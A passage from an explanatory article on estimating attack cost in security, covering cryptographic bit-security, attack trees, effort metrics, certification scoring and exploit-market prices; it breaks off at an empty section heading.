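The dispute matters less to users than its intensity suggests. An attack that needs 2^137 bit operations takes a sixty-fourth of the work of searching for an AES-128 key. If trying a key takes as much work as computing a hash, the whole Bitcoin network would still need about 170 million years to carry out the attack. In *Kyber security level?* (2023), John Mattsson argued that ML-KEM-512 is about as hard to break as AES-128 in practice, and Mike Ounsworth thought its usefulness mattered more than agreement on how to count its bits of security. PQShield (2026),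 which sells this kind of cryptography, evaluated ML-KEM for the Japanese government's cryptography programme and found its margins adequate under cost models that it considers conservative.

Anyone who remains worried can choose ML-KEM-768, the next size up, which Moody recommended as the default. It adds more than 60 bits in the simple count, though Mattsson complained that its keys and messages are about 400 bytes longer.

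### One computation for many victims

A cost model also has to account for how many victims the attacker's cost is spread across. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, an older way to agree on a secret key over an open network, relies on a large prime number that both sides know and that doesn't have to be secret. For years, much of the internet's software used the same few primes.

David Adrian and colleagues studied attacks on Diffie-Hellman key exchange in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), which introduced the Logjam attack. The best known way to break the exchange has two stages. The first takes far longer but depends only on the prime, so an attacker has to complete it only once for each prime. The second finds the key of an individual connection.

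Adrian and colleagues carried out both stages for 512-bit primes. The first took about a week on a large cluster, after which they could break a connection in a little over a minute. For a 1,024-bit prime, they estimated that the first stage would take 45 million core-years, or 45 million processor cores running for a year, and that breaking each connection would then take about 30 core-days. On cores that run at 2.5 billion cycles a second, that is about 2^82 cycles for the first stage, which is done once, and 2^53 cycles for each connection.

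The work needed to read each connection depends on how many connections the attacker wants to read. An attacker who wants only one must complete the whole first stage for it. Spread over a million connections, the first stage takes 45 core-years per connection. Spread over a billion, it takes about 16 core-days per connection, which is less than the second stage.

Adrian and colleagues estimated that special hardware costing a few hundred million dollars could process one 1,024-bit prime a year. That is too much to spend on reading one person's traffic, but the work can be reused against every server that shares the prime. Processing the most common prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular websites that used encryption, and a second prime would have exposed two thirds of the servers for a common type of virtual private network. A table of key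 lengths lists a 1,024-bit prime at 80 bits of security at most, regardless of how many people use it. Server owners could protect themselves by moving to 2,048-bit primes, or at least by generating their own so that an attacker had to start again for each one.

### Attacks that became cheaper

DES became affordable to attack without anyone finding a better method. The machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 worked by trying keys. According to van Son, each of its chips held 24 search units, and each unit tested a key in 16 clock cycles. At 40 million cycles a second, each chip tested 60 million keys a second. With more than 1,500 chips, the machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and needed less than five days for an average search. Gupta and Rana give its cost as $250,000. DES still had 56 bits of security afterward, because only the price of an operation had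 changed. At Bitcoin's prices, the same number of trials now costs a few cents.

SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, also lost bits of security. It produces a 160-bit digest, which software uses to check that a file is the one somebody signed. A forger who finds a collision, two files with the same digest, can get one signed and substitute the other. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 hashes. In 2017 researchers found one with about 2^63, after mathematicians had spent more than a decade improving on trial and error. Gupta and Rana put the effort at 6,500 years of work for an ordinary processor and 100 years for a graphics chip.

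Three years later, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more useful kind of collision, in which the forger chooses how each file begins. They ran 900 graphics cards for two months at a cost of about $75,000. They estimated that a simple collision would cost about $11,000.

SIKE was broken much faster. It was a candidate for standardization alongside Kyber, and its designers meant its smallest version to be as hard to break as AES-128. The mathematical problem behind it dated from 2011. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that found the secret key in about an hour on one processor core, or roughly 2^43 clock cycles. Adding ten or twenty bits of security in case attackers had larger budgets would have made no meaningful difference, because the attack used a part of the mathematics that earlier attacks had not used, rather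 than doing the same work faster.

Lattice sieving has improved in smaller steps. Gupta and Rana calculate that better methods published between 2008 and 2016 lowered the exponent from 0.415 to 0.292, a loss of 78 bits for a block size of 637. The exponent did not improve in the following nine years. They also listed 22 mathematical problems and designs that cryptographers have relied on. Attackers had broken ten of these, each between 6 and 22 years old at the time. Gupta and Rana concede that ten cases are too few for much statistical confidence. Since they chose the list themselves, it shows that such breaks are fairly common but is little help in estimating the odds for any one system.

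For RSA with a 2,048-bit key, the only recent change is in the estimated resources needed for an attack that nobody can yet carry out. A large enough quantum computer could factor the key's public number quickly, but today's quantum bits (qubits) make too many errors. Engineers plan to combine many noisy qubits into each reliable, or logical, qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated how large the machine would have to be if one operation in a thousand failed and each round of error correction took a microsecond. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) revised the estimate under the same hardware assumptions.

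| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy qubits | 20 million | under 1 million |
| Logical qubits | about 6,200 | about 1,400 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Running time | 8 hours | under a week |

A Toffoli gate is a three-qubit operation that accounts for much of the work in such a computation. Gidney's later design saves qubits by using two and a half times as many Toffoli gates and running for longer. Here too, whether the attack became cheaper depends on the cost model. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a full week is 168 million, so someone who could rent qubits by the hour might have saved little or nothing. For someone who must first build the machine, the main obstacle is the number of qubits, which fell to less than a twentieth of the earlier figure.

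The same key has 112 bits of security against conventional computers, so breaking it with them would take about 2^112 operations. The quantum attack uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, which is fewer than 2^33, and nearly all of its cost is in building a machine that can run it. Each paper gives one design that should work if the hardware behaves as assumed, so its qubit count is an upper bound on the number needed. Someone who plans to keep using RSA until a million-qubit machine exists is assuming that nobody will find a way to break it with fewer qubits.

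## Estimating attack effort for a whole system

Someone who wants a company's files can steal a password, bribe an employee or break into a supplier's office, and nobody can count such steps in bits. To estimate what it costs to defeat a whole system, an analyst has to list the ways in, price every step and combine the prices. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, described the usual tool for this, a diagram that has the attacker's goal at the top and branches down into the ways of reaching it. (The idea was a few years old by then. In December 1996 Schneier had filed a patent application that covered the use of such trees to calculate an attack's cost, time or probability.)

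Analysts estimate the cost of each step at the bottom of an attack tree, then work upward. They add the costs when the attacker needs every step, and take the lowest cost when any one step will do, because the attacker will pick the cheapest.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. An attacker wants files from a company's server, and the analyst has found two ways to get them. On path A, the attacker buys an exploit for the company's internet gateway for $400,000 and spends $200,000 on evading its monitoring. On path B, the attacker bribes an administrator for $150,000 and spends $50,000 on hiding the traces. The cost of breaking the system is

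min(400,000 + 200,000, 150,000 + 50,000) = $200,000

and the cheapest path is the bribe. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Path A | Path B | Cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $600,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The gateway exploit doubles in price | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The bribe rises to $750,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 |
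| A supplier holds a backup, reachable for $30,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |

Doubling the price of the exploit makes no difference, because a sensible attacker wouldn't buy it anyway. Raising the bribe does help, but only until path B costs as much as path A. In Schneier's attack tree for a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. Schneier also noted that users of the email encryption program PGP worried about the length of their RSA keys when an attacker could far more easily record the passphrase as they typed it.

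The backup in the last row existed all along, but the analyst hadn't thought of it, and nothing in the first calculation would have revealed the omission. Schneier advised analysts to pass a tree to other people and keep adding to it, possibly for months, and admitted they might still forget an attack. If every step in a tree is known to work at its listed price, the total is an upper bound on attack cost, and a newly found path can only lower it. The same is true of a cipher, but thousands of cryptographers study the same few ciphers for decades, while each company's network is different and changes every week, and perhaps a handful of people ever draw its tree.

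Guesswork in the prices also distorts the answer, usually by making it too low. Suppose two paths each really cost $200,000, and an analyst's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be $100,000 or $300,000. The lower estimate is $100,000 three times out of four, so the calculated cost averages $150,000. The more paths there are, the more likely the analyst is to have badly underpriced at least one.

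Analysts can add up the money each step of an attack takes, but not always the time. If evading the monitoring takes three months and preparing the exploit takes two, a team that can do both at once needs three months, not five. *Making Sound Cyber Security Decisions Through a Quantitative Metrics Approach*, a keynote presentation, lists the lack of a notion of time as the main limitation of attack trees, because they can't describe an attack as a sequence of events. Adding also double-counts any resource that two steps share, such as a stolen badge that opens both the office and the server room.

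Schneier called for painstaking research into each price. An analyst can look at what brokers pay for the gateway exploit, but nobody publishes prices for bribing administrators. The cost of the attack also depends on who is attacking, because an administrator who turns thief needs no bribe and pays only the $50,000 for hiding the traces. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that such prices assume the attacker hires other people to do the work. For someone skilled enough to do it alone, an estimate in hours may be more useful than one in dollars.

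### When an attack can fail

So far every step has worked. Suppose instead that path B succeeds one time in four, and that the attacker spends the full $200,000 whether it succeeds or not. Getting one success then takes four tries on average and costs

$200,000 / 0.25 = $800,000

If path A always works, it is now the cheaper one at $600,000, leaving aside the supplier's backup.

As with attacks on ciphers, the division is valid only if the tries are independent. Here, a failed try must also not alert the defender. Bribery could easily violate both conditions. If the 25% means that one company in four has an administrator who can deliver the files, repeated bribes at the other three are wasted. An administrator who reports the offer ends path B, so the attacker has paid $200,000 for a single one-in-four chance and must fall back on path A. Even if the company did nothing to make path A harder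 after the warning, starting with the bribe would cost $200,000 + 0.75 × $600,000 = $650,000 on average, compared with $600,000 for path A alone.

The $800,000 is also only an average. An attacker with exactly that much money can afford four tries, and all four fail with probability 0.75^4, or about 32%. A defender who applies the affordability test to the average would conclude that someone with $700,000 can't afford the attack, but three tries cost $600,000 and have a 58% chance of success.

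### Mean effort to failure

In the 1990s, researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, tried to calculate an attacker's effort automatically from the state of a running computer system. *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) represents the system as a privilege graph. Each point on the graph is a set of privileges, such as those of one user's account. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever holds the first set can gain the second, perhaps because the second user's password is easy to guess. An arrow can represent either a flaw or access that a user gave a colleague on purpose.

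Dacier and colleagues compared the graph to a maze with a lock on every door. The attacker can see only the doors of the rooms he has already entered, so he can't plan the route that takes the least effort in advance. To see the whole maze, he would need every set of privileges in it, and then he would have no reason to attack. An attack tree gives the cost for an attacker who knows the cost of every step, but a real attacker may waste months on a bad path.

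They assumed that an attack succeeds within time *t* with probability

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

where λ is a constant success rate, so the attack takes 1/λ on average. When one attack has to follow another, the average times add up, as costs do in a tree. When the attacker can try several at once, their rates add up. Two attacks that each take four weeks on average will produce a first success after two, whereas the tree's rule of taking the minimum would still give four. In one of their examples, every path from a certain user's account to a target took more than four weeks, but because there were several paths the average time to reach the target was about two.

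For the inputs, security experts estimate how long each known technique takes and how hard it is, on a scale of four levels. Statistics on users' habits can also provide some of the times, because an attacker who has tampered with a program must wait for the victim to run it. Dacier and colleagues used the same mathematics for effort as for time, but it is harder to justify for effort. An attacker can wait for two attacks during the same week, but a week's work on each takes two weeks' labour. Adding the rates is therefore right for effort only if work on one attack also advances the others.

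Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, tested the method on a real network. Their measure was the mean effort to security failure (METF). For an attacker who holds a set of privileges *k*, it is

METF(*k*) = *E*(*k*) + Σ *P*(*k*, *i*) × METF(*i*)

Here *E*(*k*) is the average effort before an attack succeeds, or 1 divided by the sum of the rates of all available attacks. *P*(*k*, *i*) is the probability that the successful attack yields the privileges *i*, from which the attacker continues.

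The network had more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users. Every day from June 1995 to July 1996, a program searched it for 13 common kinds of weakness and drew a new graph. Ortalo and colleagues gave each weakness one of four success rates, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, which correspond to average efforts of 10 to 10,000 units. They called their choice of rate for each attack "rather arbitrary".

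Their results depended on whether the imagined attacker ever turned back. Suppose, in an invented example using their scale, that the only way to reach the administrator's account takes 100 units of effort. A careless user then opens a second way, which starts with an easy step of 10 units and leads to a step of 1,000. The attacker will probably take the easy step first. If he can still return to the original attack, the METF falls slightly, from 100 to 92. If he never turns back, he is usually stuck with the step of 1,000 units, and the METF rises to 918, so the new weakness would appear to make the system about nine times more secure.

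The same thing happened on the real network on 24 August 1995, when one user's settings gave nearly 600 other users a new means of attack. This added 3,445 paths to the system administrators' shared privileges, and the METF for an attacker who never turns back rose by 108%. The METF for an attacker with a better memory gave more sensible results, but the program could compute it only when there were few paths, and that day there were too many. The following March, several direct attacks on the most powerful account became possible for everyone. Both versions of the METF for that target fell by 98%, which was a useful warning.

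Ortalo and colleagues also tracked the effort required by the easiest path alone. It changed only three times in 13 months across the two targets combined, so an administrator who tracked only this measure would have missed most of what happened.

None of this tested whether a METF of 1,000 meant ten times as much work for an intruder as a METF of 100. Ortalo and colleagues considered real attacks too rare to check the figures against, and thought hired testers might not behave like real attackers. They could only check that a change in the METF had a sensible cause. They intended the measure for following one system over time, not for comparing systems, so the arbitrary units matter less. The journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (1999), extended the monitoring to nearly two years. Ortalo and Deswarte, in *Quantitative Evaluation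 of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*, applied the same approach to a medium-sized bank agency, where the graph had to cover the organization as well as its computers.

### Timing people who break in

The effort figures in these models are mostly opinions. Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, at Chalmers University in Sweden, collected observations instead. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which they invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded the students' activity.

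From this and similar experiments they inferred that an attack has three phases. During the learning phase attackers rarely get in, and then mostly by luck. In the standard attack phase they work through known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, they enter the innovative phase, where they have to invent new ones and again rarely succeed. Jonsson and Olovsson report in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) that the times between break-ins during the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution, as the Toulouse researchers had assumed.

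That result is encouraging for the mathematics, but it applies only to students using known methods. Once a system's owner has fixed the well-known weaknesses, attackers must start in the innovative phase, which by definition has few successes to time. An average from the standard phase would underestimate their work. It could also overestimate the work for a professional, who already knows methods that a student would have to invent.

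Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed measuring a system's security by how much effort a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, puts into attacking it. They called this measure adversary work factor in a paper for the 2000 Workshop on New Security Paradigms. According to Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?*, they hypothesized that this effort can be quantified and reveals the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems, and they developed a way to observe and report it. Their data came from a log of what professionals did in exercises run for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Red-team specialists later treated effort as one of several kinds of measure. Sandia's *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008) has six classes, one of which covers the capabilities and commitment that an attack requires.

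When a red team breaks in, the effort it spent sets an upper bound on attack cost. A failed attempt supports only a lower bound on the average effort needed, and that bound is well below the hours spent. Suppose a team spends 500 hours without success, and assume the constant success rate of the Toulouse model. If such teams needed 167 hours on average, one in twenty would still not have succeeded after 500 hours (e^(−500/167) is about 0.05). The owner can therefore be 95% confident only that the average is above 167 hours, and only for teams of that quality working under the same rules.

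Bellevue University would like an independent body to give software a standard work-factor rating, as safes have. Safe testers can attack several identical safes with the same tools. Ortalo and colleagues pointed out that an accurate figure for a computer system would also require many attacks on an unchanging system, but theirs changed almost daily.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

None of these methods allows for an attacker who prefers an expensive path because it is safer. *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)* (LeMay, Ford and colleagues, 2011) includes the attacker's preferences in the calculation. The two main inputs to an ADVISE model are a profile of a particular adversary and a graph of attack steps, each of which requires certain skills, access and knowledge. In an example from Sanders (2012), an intruder can enter a company network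 either from inside the building or through the remote-access service, which requires the right exploit skill or a password. An intruder who can't get into the building can't attempt the local route, whatever it costs.

A simulation then repeatedly selects the step most attractive to that adversary, given its preferences about cost, reward and the chance of detection. The worked example shows how much these preferences can matter. Suppose path A costs $600,000 and carries a 10% risk of detection, while path B costs $200,000 and carries a 40% risk (again, invented figures). If being caught is as bad for the attacker as losing *x* dollars, the two paths are equally attractive when

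600,000 + 0.1*x* = 200,000 + 0.4*x*

or *x* = $1.33 million. A gang that would lose $500,000 by being caught chooses the bribe. An attacker who would lose $5 million chooses the exploit, and for that attacker a more expensive exploit does make the system harder to break, although it changed nothing in the attack tree.

This realism requires more inputs. Analysts have to supply the cost, success rate and risk of detection for every step, and describe the adversary's skills and motives. They can observe some facts about their own system, but the adversary's profile is largely guesswork. ADVISE is therefore more useful for comparing two designs against the same imagined attacker than for estimating the cost of a break-in, because errors in the profile affect both designs and may partly cancel.

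### Attack potential in product certification

Most of these methods have stayed in research. In a review of security metrics, NIST noted that researchers had reported relatively few that had proved useful in practice. Product certification is an exception in that its evaluators routinely use an effort score. Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories test products such as smart cards and firewalls, and government bodies certify the results. Its evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and Common Criteria (2025) was still publishing corrections to that edition.

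When evaluators find a possible attack, they calculate its attack potential from five factors:

- the time it takes
- the expertise of the people who carry it out
- how much they must know about the product, from public manuals to closely guarded designs
- the access they need to it
- their equipment

Evaluators assign points to each factor, with more points for scarcer resources, and add them up. The total falls into one of five bands, which FMV, the Swedish certification body, lists as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. The evaluators judge each factor themselves, guided by the standard's definitions and the results of their attempts to break the product.

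A product passes at a given level if the evaluators find no attack that an attacker with that level of potential could carry out. FMV explains that the test called AVA_VAN.2 assures resistance to attackers with Basic potential. A product can pass it even if the evaluators know of a weakness that an attacker with Enhanced-Basic potential could exploit. They record that weakness in their report, so a buyer who reads only the level on the certificate won't learn of it.

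The points give laboratories a common scale, but adding them up loses a good deal of information. On an invented scale, each factor earns up to 10 points and a total of 15 counts as Moderate. A patient amateur who needs half a year (10 points) and repeated access to the device (5) scores 15. So does an expert (8) with confidential design documents (7) who finishes in a day. The two attacks have the same rating, but a criminal who needs the contents within a week can use only the expert's. A former engineer of the manufacturer, who already has the skill and remembers the design, could carry out the expert's attack for almost nothing.

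No one can convert the total into money, because a point for time and a point for equipment have no common price. The total also mixes the effort of developing an attack, which may take six months, with the effort of repeating it on another device of the same model, which may take ten minutes.

The scale is least informative at the top. FMV requires evaluators to report remaining weaknesses only in the band just above the one they tested for, on the grounds that they typically will not recognize weaknesses that require a very high attack potential. Evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, and the most capable attackers are the most likely to use others.

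## Exploit prices as evidence of attack cost

Exploits are among the few things an attacker needs that have a market price. Exploit brokers, which buy exploits and resell them mostly to governments, publish the prices they offer. Many software makers run bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws to the maker instead. If these prices reflected the effort of finding a flaw, an analyst could look up part of an attack's cost instead of asking experts to guess it.

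Schechter's "cost to break" rests on this idea. His thesis used the market price of a vulnerability as a measure of security strength, according to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, a 2005 presentation by Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, including Schechter, distinguishes this strength from the risk of running the software, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries.

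### Rewards that rise until someone claims them

A developer who offers one large fixed reward will overpay for flaws that were easy to find, so Schechter proposed raising the reward over time until someone claims it. Suppose Alice could find a flaw for $20,000 and Bob could find one for $50,000 (invented figures). Alice would like to wait for more money, but once the reward passes $50,000, Bob has a reason to search and might claim it first, so she will probably report her flaw at around $50,000. The payment is then close to the second-lowest cost and overstates the lowest by about $30,000. The difference would be small with hundreds of equally able searchers, but it may be large if only a few teams in the world can do the work.

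Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this is an auction with one buyer and many sellers, who could collude by holding back reports until the price rises. In his example, an imaginary company guarantees $250 for any security flaw in its product and raises the reward by $1 an hour until someone reports one. (Ozment writes "$1/day", but his totals require an hourly rise.) After 32 days without a report, the reward stands at $1,018, and the company advertises the fact. It later pays an intermediary to buy a flaw in a competitor's product for $100.

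By Schechter's reasoning, breaking the company's product costs at least $250 and breaking the competitor's costs at most $100. Ozment thought the method was mainly useful for such comparisons between products. However, the $100 purchase is much better evidence of attack cost than the unclaimed reward.

### What a completed sale proves

A completed sale shows what one buyer paid for one exploit. That price is an upper bound on any attacker's cost only if the seller would also have sold to a criminal, as Schechter assumed, but many sellers would refuse. Ozment notes that software makers receive free reports from people who want a reputation or enjoy the work. If criminals could always buy an exploit for what the software maker paid, every free report would prove that the cost to break was zero.

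Nor does the price reveal what the seller spent. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists three bids that the security researcher Charlie Miller described in 2007, all for the same Linux exploit. One agency offered $10,000, which he declined. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition. The highest bid was eight times the lowest, although Miller had already done the work and its difficulty was the same for every bidder. (AI research agents did much of the compiling, and some of the dates are wrong, but most entries name the invoice, court file or news report behind the figure.)

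The best evidence comes from sellers who will deal with anyone. Financial Cryptography describes a Windows exploit that Russian hackers sold to anyone for $4,000 in the winter of 2005–06. Until Microsoft repaired the flaw, $4,000 was an upper bound on what any attacker had to pay for this component. The price is weak evidence of what it cost to find the flaw, because the sellers could spread that cost over every copy they sold.

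### What an unclaimed reward proves

Schechter's lower bound fails if finders can earn more elsewhere, and outside buyers now outbid makers for the most valuable exploits. Schneier (2025), in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, quotes Apple's announcement that it had doubled its top award to $2 million, for exploit chains that can do what commercial spyware does. Bonuses for particularly difficult targets and for flaws in beta software can raise the award above $5 million. According to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, the broker Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2026, which is $5 million more than Apple's top award before bonuses.

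Apple's announcement includes two rewards of the kind Schechter had in mind. One is $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which checks programs before a Mac runs them. The other is $1 million for broad unauthorized access to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple raised both because nobody had demonstrated a successful exploit in either category. But the rewards had been smaller until then, so the lack of exploits was no evidence about what people would demonstrate for $1 million.

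Even a reward that has stood for years overstates the bound. Suppose a search costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. The finder then collects the reward *R* with probability *q*, since someone else may report the flaw first or the maker may decide that it doesn't qualify. Searching is worthwhile only if

*p* × *q* × *R* > *c*

If a search for an exploit has a 20% chance of success, and a 50% chance of being paid if it succeeds, a $1 million reward is worth $100,000 on average, so nobody should spend more than that on a search. Five searches at $100,000 each cost $500,000 and produce one success on average. So even if every capable person has considered the reward and declined, it supports a lower bound of $500,000 on the cost of finding an exploit, half the advertised amount.

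Bounty payments are uncertain. Downing (2021) observes that programmes often have lengthy verification and opaque pricing, which can delay and reduce payment. Apple has tried to improve this with Target Flags, which let researchers prove objectively what an exploit can do and get paid before a fix is ready. Legal threats can also deter finders. *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) suggests that these threats distort the market enough to make it hard to get price data from it.

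A made-up example shows how much silence should change a company's mind. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that its product does or doesn't contain a flaw that someone could find for less than the reward. If the flaw exists, there is a 30% chance that someone will report it within a year. After a year without a report, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

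If the chance of a report were 90%, the same lack of reports would lower the probability to 9%. That chance depends on how many capable people are looking and would report what they found, and the size of the reward doesn't measure that.

A maker also has to be able to afford the guarantee. Ozment puts the budget for a rising reward at

*rt* + *vR*₀

where *r* is the rate at which the reward rises, *t* is how long the scheme runs, *v* is the number of flaws reported and *R*₀ is the guaranteed minimum. A maker that guarantees $20,000 and receives 100 reports pays at least $2 million. Ozment expected many reports to arrive just after release, when customers start using the software in settings that testers hadn't tried. Paying the reward doesn't remove the exploit from the market, either. A finder can collect it and then sell the exploit to attackers who plan to use it before the repair comes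 out. Ozment suggested withholding part of the reward if such attacks appeared.

### Offers and sales since 2007

Open auctions would have made real exploit prices public, but early attempts ran into trouble. The Register (2005) reported that Greg Hoglund had planned an auction site called zerobay.com but dropped it a few days before launch because he worried about liability. A Swiss company did launch an auction site, WabiSabiLabi, in July 2007. Vaas (2007), in *Bug Brokers*, found that researchers and brokers liked the idea of a fair market price but complained that they couldn't tell who was running the site.

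Most public prices therefore come from brokers' lists. The broker Zerodium published its price list in 2015, which Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* calls an "unusual step". The table gives the highest amounts that selected buyers have publicly offered for exploits that take over a phone. The most expensive are zero-click exploits, which work without the phone's owner doing anything.

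| Date | Buyer | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
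| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5–7 million |
| October 2025 | Apple | iPhone | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |

Completed payments are harder to find. Those in the next table come from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, except Google's bounty payment, which ForkLog reports.

| Date | Buyer | What it bought | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2007 | US government agency | Linux exploit | $50,000 |
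| 2012 | US government contractor | iPhone exploit | $250,000 |
| 2013 | Hacking Team | Flash exploit, non-exclusive | $45,000 |
| 2014 | Hacking Team | Windows exploit, exclusive | $95,000 |
| 2016 | FBI | Way into one iPhone 5C | $900,000 |
| 2022 | Google | Android chain using five flaws | $605,000 |
| 2022–2025 | Operation Zero | Eight stolen components | $1.3 million |

The $900,000 figure comes from a 2021 Washington Post report. When the FBI paid it, in March 2016, Zerodium's standing offer for an iPhone exploit was $500,000. The FBI paid more even though its job was arguably easier, since it already had the phone and Zerodium wanted a method that worked remotely. But the two prices aren't directly comparable, because they were for different goods, and the FBI was buying for its own use in one investigation while Zerodium had to resell at a profit.

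An offer of "up to" some amount also doesn't mean that anyone has ever received that much. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a budget of $30 million, enough for four to six iPhone chains at the listed price. Zerodium reportedly spent $1 million to $3 million a month in 2019, so it could have paid its top price of $2.5 million about once a month at most, with little left for other purchases.

Operation Zero raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in a single announcement, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. The firm cited "high demand on the market", and phones had not become a hundred times harder to break into. Its chief executive said Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their published prices and hadn't updated their lists. If he was right, published lists can understate prices as well as overstate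 them.

*Confirmed Historical Prices* draws on *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, which found that the maximum prices brokers published rose by about 44% a year, doubling every 23 months. The iPhone offers in the table rose a little more slowly, by about 37% a year, from Zerodium's $500,000 in 2015 to Crowdfense's $7 million in 2024, though this compares two different brokers.

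*Confirmed Historical Prices* also credits the paper with finding that deals close at 30% to 70% of the advertised maximum. That range is hard to check because so few payments are public. The nearest evidence comes from the leaked files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker, which bargained a Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000 (63% of the original price) and an Adobe Reader exploit from $100,000 to $80,500 (81%). However, the original prices were what sellers asked for, not what a broker offered to pay.

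Asking prices on criminal forums are weaker evidence still. The security company Kaspersky counted 547 listings to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits for running code on someone else's machine cost $100,000 on average, but according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*, scams are common and it is hard to confirm that the exploits work.

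### What moves a price besides difficulty

Demand and difficulty often rise together. *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a news report that attributed Zerodium's January 2019 price increases to both, and prices alone don't show how much each contributed. Prices also depend on what the buyer needs. According to *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), US purchasing rules favour large contractors and demand very high accuracy, trust and stealth, which can steer agencies toward expensive exploits. China uses shorter contract cycles and keeps using exploits after the flaws become known, so the two governments might pay very different amounts for the same flaw.

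Exclusivity can double an exploit's price, even though the work needed to make it is the same. In 2024 a forum seller asked about $30,000 for an exploit against a company's remote-access gateway, or about $60,000 to sell it to only one buyer. Someone planning a single theft may not care who else has the exploit, but an intelligence agency that hopes to use it for years cares a great deal, because every other user increases the risk of discovery.

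Buyers also pay for reliability. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) explains that the highest prices go to exploit chains that work remotely, keep working on current versions and are unlikely to attract attention. In January 2019, Zerodium offered $2 million for a zero-click iPhone exploit and $1.5 million for one that needed the owner to click. A zero-click exploit may well take more work to develop, but it is also more useful. An attacker who needs to get in only once and can tolerate a few failed attempts doesn't need an exploit that meets all of a broker's requirements.

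Part of an exploit's price covers maintenance, so the headline price is closer to the cost of a service contract than to the cost of finding a flaw. An exploit may stop working when the vendor updates the targeted software, and the seller may then have to adapt or replace it. Hacking Team paid for its 2013 Flash exploit in instalments, half up front and then two payments of a quarter each, which reduces a buyer's loss if the seller doesn't deliver.

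Legal risk usually makes a seller ask for more. Cyber Defense Magazine argues that criminals must outbid lawful bounties because their suppliers risk prison and have to launder the money. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market, found prices at or above those in legitimate markets, which is consistent with this argument. It also found that criminals who rent exploits as a service may avoid much of the development cost, so not every user necessarily pays the high sale price.

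Finally, the broker takes a commission, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* puts at 15% to 17%. At 15%, the developer of the $250,000 iPhone exploit would have kept $212,500. Other brokers set their own resale prices. Sophos reports that Exodus Intelligence offered two and a half times what Apple paid for serious iPhone exploits in August 2016, and that its customers paid for subscriptions to its exploit database, starting at around $200,000 a year. A broker's price list shows what finders can earn. A customer who wants sole use of an exploit will usually pay more, while one who shares it with other subscribers may pay much less.

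### The tools Peter Williams sold

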